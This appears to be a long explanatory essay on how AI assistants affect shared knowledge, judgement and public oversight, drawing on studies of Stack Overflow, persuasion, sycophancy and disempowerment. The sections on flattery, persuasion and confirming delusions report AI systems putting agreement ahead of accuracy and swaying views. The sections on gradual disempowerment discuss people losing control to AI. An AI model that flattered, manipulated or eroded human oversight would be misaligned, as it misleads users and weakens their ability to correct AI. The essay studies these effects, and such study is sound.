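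As AI becomes more accurate, people's decisions improve slightly at first, then get worse. When the AI's accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.3, people know 14 per cent more about their own situation but have 20 per cent less shared knowledge to apply to it. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, under a mild technical condition. Decisions eventually get worse because further improvements to already good advice help less and less, while losing shared knowledge does more harm as it becomes scarce. Nobody can prevent this alone, because each person still does best by taking the advice.

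The toy version also shows why recovery might be hard. Suppose shared knowledge has dropped to 0.12. Cutting AI accuracy to 0.2 would not be enough to reverse the decline, because the tipping point at that accuracy is 0.135. Cutting accuracy to zero would lower the tipping point to 0.10, so knowledge would start to rise. Once it passed 0.135, accuracy could be raised to 0.2 and knowledge would keep rising to 0.665.

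### The proposal to limit accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues' proposed policy follows the same two stages. If shared knowledge has fallen too far, a regulator would first suppress all personalised AI advice while people rebuilt it. The regulator would then allow the advice back, but add enough random noise to hold its precision at the level best for long-run welfare.

The regulator would have little room for error, and nobody knows either the best level of precision or the level that causes collapse. In very large communities, the best level approaches 1/*α* of the collapse level, where *α* describes how steeply the burden of effort rises. Collapse is possible only when *α* is below 1.25, so the best level is more than 80 per cent of the collapse level.

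Limiting AI accuracy is also politically difficult. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that no company wants to make its own product worse and that countries would struggle to check one another's compliance. They think limits could work in particular professions, but they prefer the original paper's other remedy, helping people share what they learn. In the model, better sharing always raises welfare and lets a community tolerate more accurate AI. But the benefit grows slowly with the number of people who pool their knowledge. Going from a million to a billion raises the safe level of AI precision by only about as much as going from a thousand to a million.

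### Do the assumptions hold?

Nobody has measured the effort elasticity on which collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely between fields, because licensing rules, liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning however good AI becomes. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic in medicine.

An elasticity of 4 would be very high. If the reward for each unit of effort halved, people would cut their effort to a sixteenth. Studies of individual workers usually find that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity well below 1, though learning that no one supervises may respond more. The critical value also depends on the model's equations. In one extension, public knowledge grows with the square root of effort, so even a little effort adds a useful amount, and the critical value rises to 8.

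Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how people respond by comparing teams or firms that adopted AI at different times and counting their public contributions, such as shared code and documentation. This would show whether people share less, but not whether the elasticity is above 4, because it measures the response to AI rather than to the reward for effort.

The model also leaves out what people do with the time that AI saves. A programmer who no longer spends hours on routine bugs might solve harder problems and publish the solutions. AI can also make publishing easier, such as by helping a doctor turn notes on a difficult case into a report. Kallel and El Louadi say that either effect could increase shared knowledge. The workplace studies they cite show that AI saves time but don't establish that people use that time to add to public knowledge.

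They also object that the model fixes the categories of knowledge in advance. It includes the loss of existing general knowledge but cannot include new kinds, such as skill in framing problems for AI and judging its output. They accept that nobody yet knows whether such skills would make up for what people lose.

Another difficulty with the model is that scientists, journalists and textbook writers produce general knowledge for a living, not just as a by-product of solving their own problems. The model fits unpaid contributors to a web forum much better than it fits university researchers.

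The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge also looks weaker for advanced AI. An assistant with both medical knowledge and a patient's history could recommend an effective treatment even if the patient knew no medicine. But that medical knowledge would still need a source, so a great deal depends on whether AI can produce it.

### What if AI makes the discoveries?

In the main version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but current systems do. AI systems proved major open results in mathematics in 2026, and Kallel and El Louadi give the earlier example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere.

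In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add a steady flow of new general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge can then no longer fall to zero. More accurate personal advice still reduces this stock because it discourages human effort, while a larger flow of AI discoveries increases the stock.

The toy version suggests that the amount AI adds to shared knowledge matters a great deal. At an accuracy of 0.5, shared knowledge would drain away if it depended on human effort alone. If AI adds the equivalent of 0.02 units of effort, knowledge settles at about 0.02. If AI adds 0.1, knowledge settles at about 0.44. That is nearly half its level without AI, even though 0.1 is only a ninth of what people contributed in that case. AI's contribution has such a large effect because it keeps enough knowledge in circulation to make human effort worthwhile.

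Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to add most to knowledge in subjects where a computer can check the result, such as games and formal proofs. Software partly fits this description, because an AI agent can run a program to see whether it works. It is harder to check whether a teaching method works in poor schools or whether a drug causes rare side effects, because someone has to run studies and collect evidence from the world. AI can help plan and analyse those studies, but an answer generated from old data adds no new evidence. The mathematical proofs therefore show that the assumption does not always hold, but they do not show that AI can replace what people contribute in every field.

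### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public, closely matches the Acemoglu model because contributors are mostly trying to solve their own problems, and the answers remain available to strangers. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the number of new questions in selected months.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
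| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The decline started before ChatGPT, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points out. But between the peak and ChatGPT's release, questions fell by only about 7 per cent a year on average. At that rate, there would still have been about 80,000 in September 2026. AI is by far the most likely reason for the difference, since it answers the same questions faster.

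Fewer questions on Stack Overflow don't necessarily mean less knowledge. The count doesn't measure how many people read the site, and PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* notes that the site still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior executive at the company responded to predictions of the site's demise by saying that the knowledge hasn't disappeared and people now get it in a different way. That is a good answer for existing knowledge, but it doesn't explain where public answers about next year's software will come from.

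The kind of question people have stopped asking also matters. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to classify a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. The basic questions that disappeared were mostly about popular topics, where AI had plenty of material to learn from. Losing them does little harm if the site already answers them well.

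Han and colleagues base their conclusion that more complex knowledge persists on shares of a shrinking number of questions. If their Python figures held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions would still have fallen by 86 per cent, from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. This rough estimate suggests that people are also sharing far less of the difficult knowledge that AI has the least material to learn from.

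Reports differ on who is leaving online communities. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing faster and faster. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier research that found newer users accounted for most of the decline, while experienced users stayed active.

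Kallel and El Louadi add that the knowledge may have moved to less visible places, such as private chats and company wikis. AI companies that train on users' conversations could pass some of it on through later versions of their assistants. Other programmers would benefit, but they couldn't read or correct the original discussion.

### Reddit and Wikipedia

In some online communities, people kept asking for help after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. It covered the six months after the release and the same months a year earlier. Relative to the hobby communities, posts asking for advice rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-written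 posts did not increase enough to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This is a good reason to distrust early estimates of ChatGPT's impact, including a widely cited one that Stack Overflow activity fell by 25 per cent within six months. It is a much weaker reason to doubt ChatGPT's role in a fall of 99 per cent in under four years. The Reddit result, however, mainly covers a time when few people were used to asking an assistant.

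The evidence on Wikipedia is mixed. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites figures showing that Wikipedia's traffic fell by 6.1 per cent as ChatGPT's grew. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and others which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, edits to the pages where editors organise their work fell by 22 to 25 per cent relative to edits to articles. This ratio dropped once, with no clear trend afterwards, and it can't show whether people also edited articles less.

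AI can also help Wikipedia grow. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) examines WikiVault, which used a language model to expand articles on Korean Wikipedia. Four weeks later, existing articles it had expanded got about twice as many views as similar articles, though this estimate is imprecise. New articles attracted extra readers only briefly. Page views don't show whether the added text was accurate, but a small-language encyclopaedia with few volunteers may gain more from AI than it loses.

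*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) fits a mathematical model to Wikipedia's monthly totals. In the best fit, AI contributes nothing to the encyclopaedia's growth before ChatGPT and contributes substantially afterwards. This is an inference from the timing, because the totals don't record whether a person or an AI wrote each page.

### How varied are the facts in AI answers?

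Peterson's simulation predicts serious harm only if AI leaves out a lot. To measure this, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing and calculated the effective number of different claims on each topic:

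*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of claims that fall into group *i*. *D* is 100 if a language model makes 100 different claims equally often, and lower if it makes a few of them most of the time.

In most families of language models, newer versions made more varied claims than older ones. But all 27 models tested produced less variety than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. GPT-5, the best model, averaged 2,621 on the measure of variety, against at least 3,110 for the web pages. Models made much more varied claims when they could draw on web pages than when they relied on their training alone. Within a family, larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

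This gap is much smaller than the one Peterson assumed, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Wright and colleagues also left out obscure topics, where AI may omit the most. Their comparison is more relevant to the range of facts that a whole society comes across. It doesn't describe what one person sees, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages or asks the same question in 200 ways. The measure also counts false claims along with true ones, so more variety isn't always better.

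Language models represented some kinds of knowledge less well than others. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers about topics connected with particular countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English version significantly more in five of eight countries, and the local version significantly more in none. People who rely on these answers may therefore miss how a country documents its own history.

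The advantage of drawing on web pages could also disappear if AI writes more of them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that answers become narrower when language models retrieve text they wrote. It warns that articles written by people could have the same effect if the content comes from AI. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and write an article about its list. An AI detector would not flag the article, because a person wrote it, but an assistant that later searches the web can retrieve the AI-generated list from it.

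### Would several different models help?

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether it is better to have one language model or several when models train on AI-written text. They divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, so that each copy learned from different material. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, divided among the copies and used to train them again. They repeated this cycle ten times.

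A single model predicted real text best at first, because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. Sixteen models started badly because each had so little data, but they improved over time. Several models still had an advantage when the researchers added some human-written text in each round.

The experiment tested how language models far smaller than today's assistants learn from one another's output, so it doesn't show that a person would learn more by consulting several assistants. People who do so now may get little extra variety, since models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended requests. The results give more support to having models that learn from different material, such as specialised ones for law or medicine, than to having more companies train on the same web pages.

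Simulations suggest that people could also protect shared knowledge by learning for themselves when an AI's answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, an older puzzle about copying. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, so it spreads. But as more people copy, fewer check whether the knowledge still fits a changing world, and in the end the community does no better than if nobody had copied. Collins and colleagues found the same result when people copy an AI system that tracks what the population believes. The community did better when people whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves. In real life, people would first have to notice the failure, and participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments usually accepted the assistant's wrong answers without noticing.

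## What follows if a few AI systems shape what most people read and believe?

Even if everyone who used an assistant stayed mentally sharp, people in a society that got most of its information from a few AI systems would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, and would have fewer ways of discovering them. They might also come to share opinions shaped by a handful of companies' design choices.

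### Why shared errors are worse than scattered ones

People often catch a false claim by comparing sources. Suppose five sources each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. All five will be wrong together only once in 100,000 questions (0.1⁵), and someone who goes with the majority will be wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time.

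Now suppose that five people ask the same assistant, which is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, and all get the same answer to each question. On average, all five will be wrong on the same one question in ten. Comparing answers won't help them find the errors, because they will agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

Most real sources fall between these extremes. Newspapers reprint the same agency reports, and an assistant may answer two people differently. The table assumes that the five sources sometimes all repeat a common source and otherwise make independent mistakes.

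| How often all five repeat a common source | All five wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 20% of the time | 2% | 2.7% |
| 50% of the time | 5% | 5.4% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

When the five sources repeat a common source only a fifth of the time, they are all wrong together 2,000 times as often as when they never repeat it.

Someone who used to rely on one newspaper is no worse off with an assistant that is wrong equally often, but the group is worse off if everyone uses the same assistant. Suppose 10,000 voters each rely on a different source, and each source is independently wrong one time in ten. About 1,000 voters will be wrong about any given fact, and the rest can outvote or correct them. If they all rely on one assistant with the same error rate, they will all be wrong about one fact in ten, and nobody will be left to outvote or correct them.

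Greater accuracy can make up for some of this. If an assistant were wrong less than 0.9 per cent of the time, people who followed it would make fewer mistakes than people who followed the majority of the five sources, and hardly anyone checks five sources. But the assistant's few errors would still reach everyone who followed it.

Asking several assistants protects against error less than it seems to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would match only a third of the time. Some of the overlap may come from wrong answers that would tempt people too.

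### How accurate are AI answers about the news?

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault (31 per cent), and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts.

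The audit covered free versions of the assistants in mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. Broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, so they have a stake in the results. The journalists did not assess human reporting by the same standard, so the audit can't show whether people who switch to assistants end up worse informed. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. Since the assistants differed so much, at least some of their faults were not common to all of them.

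NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims already circulating online. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots did so in 35 per cent of their responses, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. The share of responses that corrected the claim also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which they had done 31 per cent of the time in 2024. Some of NewsGuard's prompts imitate people trying to produce propaganda, so ordinary users should get false answers less often.

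### Which topics do assistants bring up?

An assistant can slant what people think without saying anything false, by mentioning some options and leaving out others. Studies of mass media have found that people come to see the topics they hear about most as the most important, an effect called agenda-setting. Peter and colleagues think assistants could have the same effect, with a few companies in the position newspapers and broadcasters once held.

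To see which topics post-training makes more or less common, researchers repeatedly asked language models for the best way to tackle climate change, and compared answers from models with and without this training. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in smaller models without post-training. If 5 per cent of the smaller models' answers mentioned renewable energy, about 70 per cent of the large models' answers would. Answers about political and social change, or about alternative economic systems, became much rarer. On poverty and homelessness, answers shifted towards retraining workers and a universal basic income, and away from reforming pensions or the rules for landlords.

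Most of the prompts asked for a single sentence, which leaves little room for anything but the most popular answer, and a conversation would probably bring up more. The comparison also can't show which mix of solutions is better, and nobody tested whether readers' priorities changed. But several companies' models slanted in a similar direction, so a user who compared them would not easily notice the slant. Nuclear energy was an exception, because the newest commercial models mentioned it far more often than the older open ones.

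### Writing with a biased assistant

Writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence can change people's opinions as well as their writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some were given an AI assistant set up to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to favour it in a survey afterwards.

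A later project led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Warning people that the assistant was biased, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers' explanation is that people tend to adopt views they have expressed, and those who accept a suggestion have, in effect, written the opinion themselves.

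*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) uses interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions to describe how an AI assistant influences what people write. Reading the assistant's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced much of the work of coming up with ideas. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice the assistant's influence.

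These experiments measured opinions soon after people wrote a short text, so they can't show how long the change lasts. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants one-sided. A commercial assistant's slant is likely to be weaker, but it would reach the same millions of people every day.

### Deliberate persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI can change people's political views. The study had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. The models moved people's agreement with a policy by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. In one of the three experiments, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

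Tailoring arguments to each person, which many commentators have feared, moved opinions less than half a point further on average. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence persuaded people most, but it made the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

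The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. So an accurate AI could probably persuade just as well, but a company or campaign that trained only for persuasion would have no reason to make sure it was accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with people, including champion debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Against debaters who had since had extra coaching, AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. This suggests that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more claims. Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The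 share of inaccurate claims they read barely correlated with whether they thought their partner had lied (0.05).

Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid, and few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy.

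One conversation with an AI system does little lasting harm, but a system that was people's main source of information would have many more chances to influence them. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect. Competition between campaigns offers some protection, because each side can use AI against the other. It offers less protection against the companies that supply the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they could tilt such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

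### How often do people hand over their judgement?

Shaw and Nave studied cognitive surrender on puzzles that had a right answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal effect. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

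One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could disempower this person in three ways. It might convince them that the forest is scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It might pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when they otherwise wouldn't. Or it might write their public comment and misstate their position. Losing a skill such as navigating by the stars is not disempowering in this sense, because people with GPS can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

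A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations people had with it during one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases.

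Milder cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. The researchers found moderate or severe potential in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted against their own values. Some, for example, had sent a message the assistant wrote and regretted it, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring comment.

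The true rates of harm are probably higher, because most people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the assistant. The ratings are also rough. Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, so Claude could rate a case "severe" when a human rated it "moderate" and the two would still count as agreeing. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic when they wrote the paper. Users of other companies' assistants may also behave differently.

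Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate. It is unclear whether the assistant changed, people became more willing to confide in it, or different people started sending ratings.

### Flattery

In these conversations, assistants distorted users' view of reality more often by agreeing with what they already believed than by inventing facts, which they seldom did. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Developers encourage it when they train models on users' ratings, because people like to hear that they are right. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them. Users did so less often when they showed signs of having acted against their values, but that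 was too late to prevent the harm.

Flattery also makes people more confident. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers more highly.

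Flattery and shared errors both make comparing sources less useful, but in different ways. If two neighbours ask the same assistant about their quarrel, it may tell each that the other is to blame. Unlike people who were given the same error, they will discover that they disagree, but both will be more confident, and each can cite the assistant in support.

### Can assistants make people better informed?

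AI's ability to change minds can also do good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the fall had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99 per cent of a sample of the AI's claims true. In follow-up experiments, the conversations no longer reduced belief when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or evidence.

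These results count against the view that people who talk to AI simply stop thinking, because the participants responded to evidence. But the researchers had told the AI to argue for the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The public therefore benefits only if developers want their assistants to be accurate and succeed in making them accurate.

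Many people also had no good source of information before AI assistants, so an assistant that is sometimes wrong may still give them a source they lacked. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask what an eviction notice means, and a pupil in a crowded class can ask for a second explanation. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria. Secondary pupils who attended teacher-led after-school sessions with an AI tutor for six weeks scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than pupils who did not. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

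### Could the public still oversee AI and its owners?

Voters, journalists and regulators need to notice when an AI company is misleading them or when a system is doing harm. If they could reason only with the help of that company's assistant, they would have to rely on the assistant to judge whether it could be trusted.

Sharma and colleagues summarise a broader argument by Kulveit and others (2025), who expect people to lose influence gradually, without any AI system rebelling. As AI gets better at economic and cultural work, it displaces the people who do it now. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that taxes wages needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, but it would need them much less if most of its money came from taxing AI companies. People could try to protect themselves through politics, but the companies that gain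 from automation would have more money to influence laws and public opinion.

This argument doesn't require people to become worse at thinking, since even a brilliant public could lose control if it had no bargaining power. A decline in reasoning would make things worse, because people would be slower to see what was happening. But people could fail to understand what was happening even without such a decline. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years finance, politics and science will have become too complicated for any human to understand.

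Democracies have never needed every citizen to understand everything. Most voters can't audit a bank, but auditors can, and journalists and courts can expose auditors who fail. On this view, a society needs enough specialists who can judge AI systems without relying on them, and the average user's ability matters less. Specialists could use one AI system to check another, but models that make the same mistakes would miss some of the same problems. The greater danger is that a profession stops training people who can work without AI.

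Some people also doubt that losing influence would be bad, because many aristocrats who lost power in the industrial revolution still lived comfortably, and most other people gained. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because aristocrats lost power to other people, and the law still protected them. If people lost power to AI systems or their owners, their welfare would depend on whether those in charge still cared about it.

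*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that societies may have begun putting output ahead of human flourishing long before AI. If so, AI would be speeding up an old problem, and rules aimed only at AI would not solve it.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about how many decisions people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They think that once AI is demonstrably safer, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to insist on control. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in favour of leaving decisions to AI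 where lives or safety are at stake, but had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had argued in October that the industry silently agrees that AI will push people aside. Ball said people in the industry share this view because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An anonymous AI developer quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) seems to fit that description. The developer did not want humanity to lose control permanently, but could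 see no alternative once superintelligence arrived.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" as marketing while building the same products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

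The leaders' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. They all say that people should stay in control, and they all sell systems that take over more work. Amodei's main defence was that letting AI govern society is different from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. That distinction is less clear in government than in driving. If a minister asks an assistant to compare three policies and announces the one it recommends, the assistant has completed a task, but it may also have chosen the policy. Sharma and colleagues note that British members of parliament already appear to use assistants to help write their speeches.

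## Can an AI system be part of a person's own thinking?

Most experiments on learning take the assistant away and treat what people can then do as their real ability. Supporters of the extended mind thesis, who count some outside objects as parts of the mind, would object that this is like testing people with part of their mind missing. On their view, how well someone reasons with an assistant may be part of that person's real ability.

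### Otto's notebook

This view comes from *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads and about 0.3 seconds to rotate it with a button, and they often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's rotation as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

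They generalise this into the parity principle: something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking if it were done inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends the idea to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

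Clark and Chalmers count only some written notes as beliefs. The notebook of Otto, their imagined Alzheimer's patient, qualifies because he uses it constantly, can consult it easily, automatically trusts what it says, and accepted the information when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the last condition is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail several of these tests for most people.

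Clark and Chalmers think that whether a resource is part of a person's thinking depends on whether it is reliably there when needed. They see some merit in the objection that people's real abilities are the ones they can take anywhere, but point out that brains also stop working properly when people are asleep or drunk.

Other critics accept that people think with the help of tools but deny that the tools are part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls this view embedded cognition. Coffee, for example, may help someone solve a problem without being part of their thinking. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* says that the idea of the extended mind has had little influence on cognitive science, and that few scientists model people's notebooks as part of their minds.

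### Does an assistant qualify?

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that remembering this should change how we see both the threats and the promise of AI. He also thinks AI users need new skills. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", the habits people need so that handing over mental work improves their thinking instead of degrading it. On this view, people should be as careful about what they let AI do for them as they are about what they let into their heads.

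Clark and Chalmers's four conditions fit an assistant less well than they fit a notebook.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | An assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | Only for heavy users |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes, with a phone and a connection |
| Automatic trust | Yes | Often |
| Accepted in the past | Yes, he wrote it down | Rarely, because most answers are new to the user |

The last condition applies to beliefs. Someone who asks an assistant for an address they never knew is learning it, so they did not already believe it. But the Tetris example concerns a process, which can count as thinking even if nobody accepted its result in advance. A writer who spends an hour testing an argument against an assistant's objections has a better claim to be thinking with it than someone who asks it for a fact.

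An assistant could be part of a person's thinking even though it doesn't work like a brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of extended-mind theorists who think a tool can be part of someone's thinking by adding something the brain can't do well alone. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo prefer a new category, "midtended" cognition, for work that falls between what a person creates intentionally and what an outside process contributes.

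A more serious difficulty is that an assistant is more like another person than a notebook. Otto's notebook contains what he wrote in it, whereas an assistant works out its own answer, and the company that owns it can change how it does so overnight. When a friend works out a train route for you, you would normally say your friend did the thinking and you took their word for it.

Clark and Chalmers can reply that other people can be part of someone's mind too, if there is enough trust, reliance and access. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife, Nell, to recognise people at tournaments. But Nell Wooden presumably wanted her husband to greet the right people, whereas an AI company also wants customers to keep paying. Clark and Chalmers also leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in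 his notebook. The same question arises when a software update changes an AI system for millions of users at once.

### The problem of automatic trust

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that automatic trust, which under the theory helps make a tool part of the mind, is also the main mistake people make when working with AI. Someone who uses a language model well checks its answers, so the model is "consulted, not extended". If so, assistants are most clearly part of the minds of those who use them worst, such as the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments who accepted wrong answers without checking them.

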